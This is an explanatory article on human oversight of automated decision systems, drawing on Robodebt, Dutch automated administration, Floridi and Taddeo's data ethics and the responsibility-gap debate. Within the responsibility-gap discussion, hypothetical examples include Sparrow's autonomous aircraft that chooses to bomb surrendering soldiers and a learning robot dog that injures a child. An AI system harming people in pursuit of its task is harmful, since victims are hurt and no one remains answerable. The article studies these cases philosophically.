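# Human oversight of automated decisions: what happens to responsibility, fairness and human rights when people are removed

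## What is automated, and where people stand in the process

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people monitor systems that make decisions about other people, with the power to correct, override or stop those systems. Public agencies and companies use such systems to handle benefit claims, tax returns, traffic offences, loans and job applications. The subject spans ethics, law and the study of how people work with machines. Much of it concerns how officials who once judged cases one at a time have handed more and more of that work to software, a change that began long before present-day artificial intelligence (AI).

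An automated decision is an outcome affecting a person that a system produces without a human judging the case. The software can be very simple. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers systems that apply fixed rules as well as systems that learn from data. Robodebt, a scheme through which the Australian government tried to recover welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2019, depended on little more than division. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an Australian investigation report on six people connected with the scheme, the system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared each share with the income the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was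 larger, the agency invited the person to show that no income had gone unreported, and it demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so. For example, if someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then legitimately claimed benefits for six months out of work, averaging would give 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, and the person would appear to have hidden that amount in each fortnight out of work.

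An analysis pipeline turns data into a finding or a decision through a series of steps, such as collecting and cleaning the data, modelling it, setting thresholds and reporting the results. The output of one pipeline is often the input to another. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Dutch tax authority's computers determine a citizen's official income, which other agencies then use to calculate means-tested payments.

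Human oversight means that people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding, suspending and disregarding an output as the ways to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also requires monitoring and intervention, but adds that oversight must be deliberate. Under its definition, an organisation must assign someone the role and train them for it, so an employee who happens to notice a mistake does not count as overseeing the system.

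### Systems that decide and systems that advise

A system decides when its output takes effect without a person's judgement, and it advises when a person still has to choose. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people tend not to distinguish in ordinary speech. In a bank, software may predict that an applicant will fall behind on a loan and recommend refusal. A loan officer then decides, and a mailing system sends the letter. If the bank removes the loan officer, the recommendation becomes the decision, even though the scoring software is unchanged.

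Even when an officer makes the final decision, how automated it is depends on how much the officer relies on the software. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, began to use the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool. Some scholars call this arrangement quasi-automation. The EDPS does not class every advisory tool as an automated decision-maker, but it recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should treat and supervise the system as if it ran alone.

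### Four positions around the loop

Writers on oversight usually describe a person's place in relation to a loop. The image comes from control engineering, where sensors inform a controller, the controller instructs motors, and the results return to the sensors. Engineers can also route this circuit through a human operator. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the image suits decision systems badly, because a decision about a person does not normally travel back to all the places the data came from. They also point out that colleagues who keep each other "in the loop" only share information, whereas an operator in a control loop gives instructions. Someone who receives a copy of every decision may be in the loop in the office sense but control nothing. The objection is fair, and the way to meet it is to ask what the person in each position can see and change.

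A person in the loop approves each decision. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who works with a tool that highlights suspicious regions in a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed. The radiologist sees both the scan and the tool's marks, and can write a different diagnosis before anyone treats the patient.

When a person is on the loop, the system acts without waiting for permission, but the person watches it and can step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, name financial fraud detection as a suitable case. The bank's software passes or blocks card payments within moments. An analyst sees only the alerts, and can release a blocked payment or hold a suspicious one.

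A person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its overall results. In the radiologist's hospital, this might be a clinical safety officer who checks whether the scanning tool has become less accurate in recent months. The officer reviews error rates, not individual cases. If the rates are bad, the officer can press for the developers to retrain the tool or for the hospital to withdraw it. That protects future patients but doesn't help a patient whose bleed the tool missed last week.

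A person who is out of the loop has no part in the decision. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how speeding fines in the Netherlands reached this point in the 1990s. A roadside camera photographed the licence plate, police clerks fed the data into a computer, and a central collection agency's system turned the file into a fixed fine and sent it. A prosecutor looked at the case only if the driver appealed. Under the older procedure, a police officer could let a driver off with a reprimand. A prosecutor could also lower the fine if a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this reduction.

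Sources use these labels less consistently than this list suggests. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use "human-in-command" to mean something close to a person over the loop, and Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, examine the term alongside in, on and out of the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić define human-in-command as ultimate authority over a system, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's recommendations in a clinical trial, which most readers would call being in the loop.

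### A pipeline for benefit claims

An invented example shows where people stand in the process. A welfare agency uses a system, here called the example pipeline, to score one million benefit claims and flag some for investigation. The pipeline has seven stages, and caseworkers used to do most of the same work by hand.

| Stage | What happens in the pipeline | Who did the job by hand |
|---|---|---|
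| Data collection | Software gathers claim forms, tax records and entries from the population register | A caseworker questioned the claimant and contacted the employer |
| Cleaning | Scripts remove duplicates, match names across databases and fill gaps | The caseworker, who asked about anything unclear |
| Labelling past cases | Analysts mark old claims as "in order" or "overpaid" | Nobody formally; experienced caseworkers remembered how earlier claims had turned out |
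| Training a model | A program looks for patterns that went with overpayment and builds a scoring formula from them | Senior caseworkers, who taught new colleagues what to look for |
| Setting a threshold | Managers choose the score above which a claim counts as suspect | Each caseworker, within the limits of the workload |
| Flagging claims | The system marks every claim above the threshold | The caseworker, with a superior's signature |
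| Sending letters | The system sends a letter that asks the claimant for proof | The caseworker, who wrote or telephoned and heard the answer |

The last column resembles what real offices did. Bovens and Zouridis describe Dutch student-grant officers who knew many of their applicants, estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang a student's dean to ask about progress. In Australia, the overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how compliance officers worked before the automated system. They checked the file, contacted the recipient to see whether a discrepancy had an innocent explanation, and asked the employer for detailed pay records if it did not.

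The earlier system was not always fair. The Dutch officers gave some young women smaller grants on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes, and one head of department refused a student he had seen arrive by car. But each of these officials was considering a particular applicant. The pipeline splits the caseworker's job among analysts, engineers and managers, most of whom never look at a claim.

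Some of the most routine stages have a large effect on the outcome. In Robodebt the software sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice, so a data-cleaning error became evidence against the recipient. Labelling can also introduce errors, because if an official wrongly marked a past claim as overpaid, the model will learn that mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging claims finds more overpayments but also flags more claims that are in order, so whoever sets it is deciding how many people will receive a letter when they have nothing to hide.

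In the example pipeline, a flag is a recommendation if an investigator reads each flagged claim between the last two stages, before a letter goes out. If the flag triggers the letter without that review, the decision to open an investigation is automated.

### How people leave the process

Suppose the agency's caseworkers at first read every claim and treat the score as one more item in the file. As the number of claims grows, a backlog builds up, and managers ask staff to read only the flagged claims. A year later, someone notices that staff agree with nearly all the flags, so the agency starts sending letters automatically and has a reviewer read a sample of them each month. When the budget tightens, the agency moves the reviewer to the complaints desk. Each change has an ordinary administrative reason, and the agency can reach this point without anyone proposing that people stop judging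 claims.

With each change, a person sees fewer cases, and different ones. A caseworker who reads every claim may spot an overpayment that the score missed. Staff who read only flagged claims can't do that, but they can still stop a letter before it goes out. A reviewer who checks a monthly sample finds wrong flags after the letters have arrived, and so is closer to being over the loop than in it. Staff at the complaints desk see only the cases that claimants bring to them, so they find a wrong flag only if the person flagged objects.

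Agencies use most of these arrangements. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014, and that civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international element and the database held too little information. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that the Dutch submitted each year. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling as one control among many, with auditors reading a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Sampling adds protection when it supplements case-by-case review, but weakens oversight when it replaces that review.

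Bovens and Zouridis give the fullest history of how people were gradually removed from a decision process, in their account of the Dutch student-grant office. In the mid-1960s, the office's first computers only stored information and printed what officers had decided. But automating one step forces an office to standardise the steps before it. To print decisions from a template, the office had to sort them into categories. Once it had categories, it could assess most applications by a standard method. That method needed a fixed set of facts, so the office could standardise its questions too. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they exercised little judgement and pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A new law in 1986 replaced them with clerks who typed in forms. The computer decided, and a person assessed an application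 only if the student lodged an objection. Some ten years later, students began to enter their own data, and the clerks started to disappear as well.

People are sometimes removed abruptly or by design. The Dutch moved traffic fines to the new system in a single reform in 1990. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, Robodebt's planners wanted to reduce, and preferably eliminate, human involvement at the agency's end because the predicted savings depended on it. They left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would respond online. Compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year; from September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notifications a week. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, a poor sign for any system that relies on people to object. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended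 that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to seek review, and that departments explain in plain language how the process works.

People still work in such organisations, but on the system instead of on cases. Bovens and Zouridis regard system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the successors of the old caseworkers, since somebody must turn a statute into instructions for a computer. The designers of the student-finance system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A misreading in the software affects everyone to whom the rule applies, not just one caseworker's applicants. Front-line staff may also keep some room for judgement. Zouridis and colleagues note that in legally complex fields officials can still influence a result by how they enter a case.

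### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A claimant who receives a wrong letter and asks who should answer for it may be asking about moral responsibility, accountability or liability. People are morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it, usually because they had control over it and knew what they were doing. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or face punishment, and it can exist without blame.

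Robodebt shows that officials can be held accountable without being held criminally liable. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while the scheme was being prepared, and the other had misled the Ombudsman who later investigated it. Both had to explain themselves to the commission, which published its findings. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

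## Floridi and Taddeo's account of data ethics

The question of who should answer for a wrong letter belongs to a field many philosophers call data ethics. In *What is Data Ethics?* (2016), Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo set out what they thought the field should cover, and named the shrinking role of people in automatic processes as one source of the problems it addresses. Both were philosophers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science.

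Floridi and Taddeo's paper is only a few pages long because they wrote it as an introduction to a theme issue of the journal *Philosophical Transactions A*, published in late 2016. The issue grew out of a workshop that the University of Oxford hosted in December 2015 to work out what research on ethics the new Turing Institute should do. Floridi and Taddeo had to show how the issue's fourteen articles fitted together, so they mostly classify problems and leave much of the arguing to others.

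### Three axes

Floridi and Taddeo define data ethics as the study of moral problems that concern data, algorithms and related practices, in order to find morally good solutions. It covers every stage from generating or recording data to sharing or using them. The algorithms include machine learning, robots and internet bots, and the practices include programming, hacking and writing professional codes.

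The ethics of data deals with the collection and analysis of large datasets. One of its problems is re-identification, in which someone links several anonymous datasets and works out who is in them. Another is group privacy. Even if nobody can pick out an individual, an analyst may be able to identify a type of person, and others can then discriminate against everyone of that type.

The ethics of algorithms deals with increasingly complex and autonomous systems. Its main question is whether designers and data scientists are responsible for results they did not foresee or want. It also covers auditing algorithms for effects such as discrimination.

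The ethics of practices concerns the people and organisations in charge of data processes, and what their professional codes should require. Floridi and Taddeo name its central issues as consent, privacy and secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

Floridi and Taddeo call these three lines of research axes because most problems involve more than one of them. They picture an ethical problem as a point in a space, with a value on each axis. Suppose the welfare agency in the example pipeline obtains tax records that another office collected for a different purpose. A script attaches one to the wrong claimant, and the scoring formula treats the resulting gap in income as a sign of overpayment. The wrong flag that follows is a problem of practices, data and algorithms at once. If the agency corrects only the formula, the bad match stays in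 its files and may cause another error. The space is a metaphor, since Floridi and Taddeo give no scale for any axis and no way to work out a problem's position.

Because the axes are intertwined, Floridi and Taddeo argue that data ethics should be a macroethics, meaning one framework for the whole space instead of a separate response to each new problem. *Ethics When You Least Expect It*, an article on teaching data ethics, supports this from the practitioner's side, arguing that choosing a dataset or designing a database can seem harmless to the person doing it and still lead to serious ethical trouble later.

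Other writers use the name much more narrowly. In *Big data ethics, machine ethics or information ethics?*, Zuber, Kacianka and Gogoll (2022) sort the ethics of information technology into micro, meso and macro levels. They put big data ethics on the micro level, among the branches that deal with a single technology or domain, and take it to be about data quality, data processing and the proper use of statistics. Much of this disagreement is over terminology, since Floridi and Taddeo's definition also covers algorithms and practices.

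### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Taddeo also describe data ethics as a change in the level of abstraction at which people study ethical problems. A level of abstraction is a choice of which features of a thing to observe for a given purpose. In their example, an engineer who wants to improve a car's aerodynamics looks at the shape, weight and material of its parts, while a customer who cares about its appearance looks at the colour and may ignore all of those features.

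In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable, together with the set of values it can take and a statement of which feature of the system it represents. One might describe a traffic light in Rome with a single observable, colour, whose values are red, amber and green. Those three values would not be enough in Oxford, where the lights show red and amber together for part of the cycle. In either city, describing only the colour leaves out the height of the light and how long it has been showing each colour.

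A poorly chosen level can make an orderly process look random. Floridi imagines someone who watches a game of chess but can see only which column each piece is in. To this observer, a rook moving along its column seems to stay still, and captures are unpredictable. Someone who sees only the rows has the same problem, but the two observers could reconstruct the whole game by combining their views. Combining the three axes can help in the same way. An auditor who examines only the example pipeline's formula may find no fault, and a lawyer who examines only how the agency obtained its tax records may find none either. Together they might notice that the formula relies on a detail that the tax office never needed to record accurately.

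*On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014) questions whether it is clear what the levels are and how anyone should specify them. The method also raises a worry about relativism, which Floridi addresses briefly in *The method of levels of abstraction* (2008). If any set of observables will do, a welfare agency could judge its system by money recovered and letters sent, and conclude that it works well. One reply is that the purpose of a study limits the choice of observables. In Floridi's wine example, someone placing an order needs to know the supplier and the price, and the features on a tasting sheet are irrelevant. Similarly, anyone who wants to know whether an agency treats claimants fairly has to count how many it wrongly flags. This reply explains why the choice isn't arbitrary, but it leaves open whose purpose should guide the study.

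Floridi and Taddeo use the method to tell a short history of their subject. In the late 1960s, writers on computer ethics took a human-centred view, asking about the professional responsibilities of the people who designed and used computers. In the mid-1980s, attention moved to the computer itself, a tool that could reshape social life because people could adapt it to almost any task. In the 2000s, the focus became information, from its creation to its possible destruction. Floridi and Taddeo propose data as the next focus, because problems of privacy, trust or responsibility begin when people collect and process data, before the data become information. They therefore reject labels such as "robo-ethics", which direct attention back to the hardware.

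Floridi and Taddeo concede that the move from information to data is probably "more semantic than conceptual". But a data-centred view also includes data that cause something to happen without informing anyone, which matters for human oversight. For example, a claimant's score informs an official who reads it and decides to investigate, but a score that automatically triggers a letter affects the claimant even though nobody has learned anything from it.

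### The claim about human involvement

Floridi and Taddeo list three developments in the first paragraph of the paper: the growing use of data, the growing reliance on algorithms to make decisions, and "the gradual reduction of human involvement or even oversight over many automatic processes". They write that these raise pressing issues of fairness, responsibility and respect for human rights, among others. They do not argue for the claim or say which development causes which problem. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *What is data ethics?* (2016), instead describes reliance on algorithms as "combined with" the reduction in human involvement, which suggests that removing people makes the other problems worse.

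The phrase "or even oversight" distinguishes the loss of oversight from the loss of involvement. An agency reduces involvement when its staff stop deciding cases, and reduces oversight when they also stop watching the system that decides. The Dutch traffic-fine system removed people from the decision but kept a prosecutor for appeals, so it reduced involvement much more than oversight.

The sentence is plausible, but it needs an argument behind it. One way to supply the argument is as follows:

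1. People are taking less part in automatic processes that affect others, and in some cases they oversee those processes less.
2. Responsibility, fairness and respect for human rights have relied on people taking part.
3. Nothing yet does the work that those people did.
4. Therefore responsibility, fairness and respect for human rights are all at risk.

The Dutch and Australian histories support the empirical claim that people are taking less part in decisions about individual cases, but they also show people moving from handling cases to designing the system. Whether human involvement has fallen or only moved therefore depends on what counts as taking part. Courts and regulators face this question when they decide whether a person played a real role in a decision. It also arises for long analysis pipelines and AI agents, where a machine may carry out many steps between human choices.

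The premise about reliance combines three claims, about responsibility, fairness and human rights, and one could be true while another is false. Testing the claim about responsibility means asking whether anyone is to blame when no person decided, and whether accountability disappears or falls on someone who had little control. Floridi has separately proposed holding everyone in a network responsible if their actions contributed to a harm, whether or not they were at fault. Testing the claim about fairness means comparing automated decisions with those that people make. Dutch officials cut women's grants because the women could sew, so human involvement alone does not make a decision fair. The claim about human rights depends on whether a right requires a human decision or only a correct one. A right to be heard by a person requires a person, whereas a right to a benefit might not.

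The most practical premise is that nothing yet protects people as well as the old caseworkers did. It would be false if audits, better software or new human roles gave equal protection. Research on whether human reviewers catch a system's errors, and on what they need to do the job, bears directly on this premise. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) return to the problem in *Human control of AI systems*, where they compare supervisory control of a system with human–machine teaming and ask how well each suits systems based on foundation models.

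Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is only that responsibility, fairness and human rights are at risk. A person could accept it and still think that an automated system does more good than harm.

### The danger of too much caution

Floridi and Taddeo think it would also be wrong to give up the benefits of data science. They describe two dangers, social rejection and excessive regulation, and compare the task of data ethics to steering between Scylla and Charybdis, two sea monsters of Greek myth.

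Social rejection happens when an organisation ignores ethical problems and the public turns against its project. Floridi and Taddeo's example is care.data, a programme to collect patients' records from family doctors in England in a central database. *Human-Data Interaction* (2014) lists it among several cases, including a supermarket chain's plan to scan customers' faces, in which public concern seemed negligible at first but could then grow quickly and forcefully. An organisation therefore can't assume that the public consents to a project because few people object at first.

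Floridi and Taddeo argue that there is also an opposite danger, in which lawmakers put too much weight on individual rights in the wrong contexts and the rules may become so rigid that society loses much of the value of data science. They cite amendments that the European Parliament's civil liberties committee first proposed to the EU's data protection regulation. This example is less developed than care.data, since they identify the amendments by number but don't explain what harm they would have done. *Aspects of Data Ethics in a Changing World* quotes their warning with approval and adds that risk can be eliminated only by giving up all benefit.

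It follows that missed opportunities matter morally, and Floridi and Taddeo write that designers and data scientists may be responsible for them as well as for unwanted consequences. Suppose the welfare agency keeps its caseworkers, so eligible people wait three months for money that software could have paid in a week (the figures are illustrative). The agency would owe those people an explanation too. This makes the argument about human involvement harder to apply, because the harm that human involvement prevents must be weighed against the harm that delay causes. Floridi and Taddeo say that projects should aim to be socially acceptable or, better, socially preferable, but they do not say how to tell when protection has gone too far.

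### A map of the problems that algorithms raise

In the same year, Brent Mittelstadt, Floridi, Taddeo and others published a more detailed map of the ethics of algorithms, which Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues later updated in *The Ethics of Algorithms*. The map applies to algorithms that turn data into evidence for a conclusion and then trigger an action based on that conclusion. Of its six concerns, three are about the quality of the evidence, two are about the effects of the action, and one, traceability, is about both.

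| Concern | What it may lead to | Illustration from the example pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | Unjustified actions | Overpayment was common among past claimants who moved house often, but this does not show that a particular claimant was overpaid |
| Inscrutable evidence | Opacity | An investigator cannot tell which facts raised a claimant's score |
| Misguided evidence | Unwanted bias | Caseworkers used to check one district more than others, so the training data contain more overpayments from there |
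| Unfair outcomes | Discrimination | The system wrongly flags one group more often than another |
| Transformative effects | Loss of autonomy and privacy | Claimants turn down short jobs because a change in income may bring a letter |
| Traceability | Difficulty in assigning moral responsibility | Nobody can reconstruct which step, or whose choice, produced a wrong flag |

The map has no separate entry for the removal of people, but its concerns about traceability and unfair outcomes correspond to Floridi and Taddeo's worries about responsibility and fairness. Its concern with autonomy and privacy covers part of their worry about rights. The concerns about evidence help explain what a caseworker contributed. Before the agency acts on a pattern, someone who knows it is only a correlation can ask the claimant what happened.

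For the update, Tsamados and colleagues searched four databases for work from November 2016 to March 2020. They found 4,891 different papers, chose 180 for full review and kept 118. They concluded that the six categories still held. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Floridi and Taddeo had helped to draw the original map and were also on the team for the update, and the search terms included words such as "fairness", "autonomy", "transparency" and "traceability", which match the map's categories. Such a search would tend to miss problems that the map had left out. The team did report one omission, the growing debate about how to use algorithms for social good.

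The update is more useful for what it adds within the categories. On inconclusive evidence, it warns that more data can make the problem worse by creating more chances to find meaningless correlations. On opacity, it treats transparency as a means to other ends, and one with drawbacks. If the welfare agency published its scoring rules, claimants with good digital skills might learn to avoid being flagged while others could not. On traceability, it discusses agency laundering, in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect action by blaming an algorithm. When journalists found that Facebook let advertisers target an antisemitic category of users, the company replied that algorithms had created the category from what users had entered, and that it had never intended this use.

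### Criticisms and replies

Critics often complain that ethical frameworks are too broad to guide anyone. *Paper vs. practice*, a study of data professionals in the Dutch public sector, opens with a speaker from the field notes who knew that algorithms should be explainable and officials accountable, but asked "yes but how?" In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) thinks the problem is starting from frameworks and principles at all. The essay cites a US commission on research with human subjects, whose members usually agreed about particular cases and disagreed only when they turned to general moral reasoning. Companies can also adopt principles for show, since principles are easy to publish and hard to enforce.

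Van Maanen's complaint applies only partly to Floridi and Taddeo. Its main example is a different paper, in which Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed principles for AI. *What is Data Ethics?* contains no list of principles, and Floridi and Taddeo left the detailed work to the other articles in the issue. A broad map is also compatible with the study of cases. Someone investigating a faulty formula can use it as a reminder to check the data and the agency's instructions as well. But Van Maanen is right that a caseworker can't learn from it what to do with a doubtful flag.

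The criticism about power is more serious. Hasselbalch (2019), in *Making sense of data ethics*, notes that Floridi and Taddeo describe their own shift as largely semantic, and proposes a "data ethics of power" that studies how data systems distribute power between institutions and citizens. *Data justice* similarly starts from the political and economic arrangements that make large-scale data collection possible. Van Maanen, who draws on the political philosopher Raymond Geuss, wants people to begin by asking who does what to whom, and for whose benefit.

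This criticism applies to Floridi and Taddeo's description of a "gradual reduction" in human involvement, which reads as if nobody had chosen it. In Robodebt, planners chose to remove people because the predicted savings depended on it, and the resulting errors harmed welfare recipients. The ethics of practices can address these facts, since it covers the strategies and policies of organisations. But its central issues are consent, privacy and secondary use, and someone who worked through them might never ask who had wanted the staff removed. Tsamados and colleagues accept part of this criticism when they write that designers cannot "optimise around" existing economic, social and political power.

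Critics can also object that the framework does not rank values. Floridi and Taddeo want to maximise the value of data science while respecting human rights, but they offer no rule for cases in which these aims conflict. Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, had already complained that the practical implications of Floridi's earlier theory were mostly unclear, and this complaint also applies to the 2016 paper. Doyle also objected to the earlier theory's claim that everything that counts as an information object has some intrinsic value. Those objections do not automatically carry over, because the 2016 paper builds on information ethics without relying on that claim.

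One possible reply is that no fixed ranking exists. Zuber and colleagues point out that doctors can treat healing as their guiding value, whereas software developers work in too many settings for a single value to guide them all. This is a reasonable defence of a research agenda, but a manager who sets the threshold in the example pipeline still has to decide how many wrong flags are acceptable for each overpayment found. Floridi and Taddeo's framework identifies that choice as ethical but does not help the manager make it.

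## Whether anyone is responsible when no person decided

Floridi and Taddeo listed responsibility among the things at risk when people are less involved in automatic processes. Philosophers usually discuss this worry as the responsibility gap, a situation in which a harm seems to call for a responsible person but nobody meets the conditions for being one. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), and much of the later debate is about whether such gaps exist and whether they matter.

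### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from an ordinary view that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the particular facts surrounding their action (the knowledge condition) and were free to choose among suitable alternatives (the control condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists similar conditions as common ground among most analyses. People tend to excuse a driver who loses control because the brakes fail without warning, or a nurse who unknowingly gives the wrong drug because the bottle was mislabelled.

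The argument then runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Some machines learn while they operate, and their makers and operators can neither predict nor control some of what these machines do.
3. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for that behaviour.
4. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so no one is responsible for it.

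The first premise is about how people usually assign responsibility for machines. A manual describes how a device will behave, which passes control from the maker to the operator. People who burn down their house while using a candle are normally to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes neither is to blame. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

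To support the second premise, he changes the Mars example. The vehicle now films the ground it crosses, records how difficult it was to cross, and uses these records to judge similar-looking ground. It again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle was acting on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. In a third example, a version of Sony's robot dog AIBO runs into a small child after learning that galloping saves battery power.

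Matthias argues that better engineering would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Programmers who wrote every line of a program could inspect and correct it, but the knowledge in a neural network is spread over numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Its makers can only test how it behaves, and those tests go out of date if it keeps learning in use. A human supervisor often cannot help either, because the machine may work too fast or have information the supervisor lacks. Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, and concludes that moral practice and legislation must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

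He treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the argument look broader than it is. The argument is mainly about blame, and liability can exist without blame.

The second premise is also open to question, because it depends on exactly what a person has to foresee. In a fourth example, a system looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places that have no experienced pathologist, and its developers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limitations beforehand. But this programmer foresaw that there would be false alarms and chose to have more of them, even though nobody could foresee which patients would receive one. Matthias sets such statistical knowledge aside because it is no guarantee against error. That seems too hasty,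 since a company that sells a toy knowing that one in a thousand will catch fire is responsible for the burns even if it cannot know which children will be hurt.

### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war and reaches a harsher conclusion. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned. It acted for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

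Sparrow asks whom to charge instead. The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous weapon can make choices that they did not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the weapon is a better candidate, since officers who order artillery fire accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target, and if the weapon really does, the officer would be answering for a decision that someone or something else made. The last candidate is the machine, but holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment requires a kind of suffering that people would find morally compelling. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it into battle would still put a person's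 life at risk.

Sparrow then adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He concludes that it is wrong to deploy such weapons. An army could declare the officer responsible, but it might then punish someone for what they could not control. Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but do not understand enough to bear the blame themselves.

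Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would give the victims' families someone to confront. It is less clear whether the person would deserve blame, since promising to take the blame does not give that person the control that was missing. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks more generally whether people can become responsible for harm caused by AI just by saying that they take responsibility.

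Sparrow's argument concerns highly autonomous machines, and he accepts that the weapons of his time were more like artillery. A formula that scores benefit claims is also more like artillery. But two of his points apply well beyond war. He writes that bereaved relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and a person whom an agency wrongly accuses has a similar, if much smaller, claim. He also doubts that having a human approve every strike would solve the problem, because a pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe may approve a wrong strike when the computer is wrong. An investigator who sees only a claimant's score is in much the same position.

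### A wrongly accused claimant

Suppose a claimant in the example pipeline is a cleaner on short contracts. Her claim is in order, but the system fails to match two versions of her employer's name and counts one job twice, as Robodebt's software sometimes did. Her score passes the threshold, and she receives a letter asking her to prove her income, although nobody has read her claim. Suppose also that the agency flags 20,000 of its one million claims, and that tests before the launch suggested 30% of flags, or 6,000, would be wrong. These figures are illustrative.

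| Person | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who wrote the name-matching script | Could have tested it on more spellings | Could know that some names would fail to match, but not that hers would |
| Analyst who labelled past claims | Could have set doubtful claims aside | Could know that some labels were wrong, but not how they would affect her score |
| Data scientist who trained the model | Could have chosen a simpler model | Knew the error rate, but may be unable to explain her score |
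| Manager who set the threshold | Could have raised it, or had an investigator read each flagged claim | Knew that about 6,000 wrong flags would follow |
| Clerk who runs the mailing system | Could not hold back a letter | Knew nothing about any claim |

Nobody foresaw this letter to this woman, but the manager clearly foresaw that people like her would receive such letters. That general foresight is the more reasonable standard of responsibility for decisions made in bulk, since otherwise an official could avoid responsibility for any number of errors by not finding out whom they affected. The manager does not necessarily deserve blame, because the same threshold also finds 14,000 real overpayments, and the manager may have weighed the harms carefully.

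The scoring formula also stays the same until the agency retrains it, so it does not involve the continual learning that troubled Matthias. Responsibility is hard to assign because the agency has divided the work among people who each see only a small part of it. Robodebt's income averaging involved no learning, and anyone who understood the arithmetic could have predicted that it would produce errors for people with irregular earnings.

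### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four related problems, and that systems that do not learn can also cause these problems.

A culpability gap exists when a wrong has occurred but nobody can legitimately be blamed for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an avoidable crash involving a partly automated car. The driver, the manufacturer, the software suppliers, the other drivers whose data improved the system and the agencies that regulate traffic all played some part, and each may have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this matters partly because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care, and because victims are less likely to be compensated.

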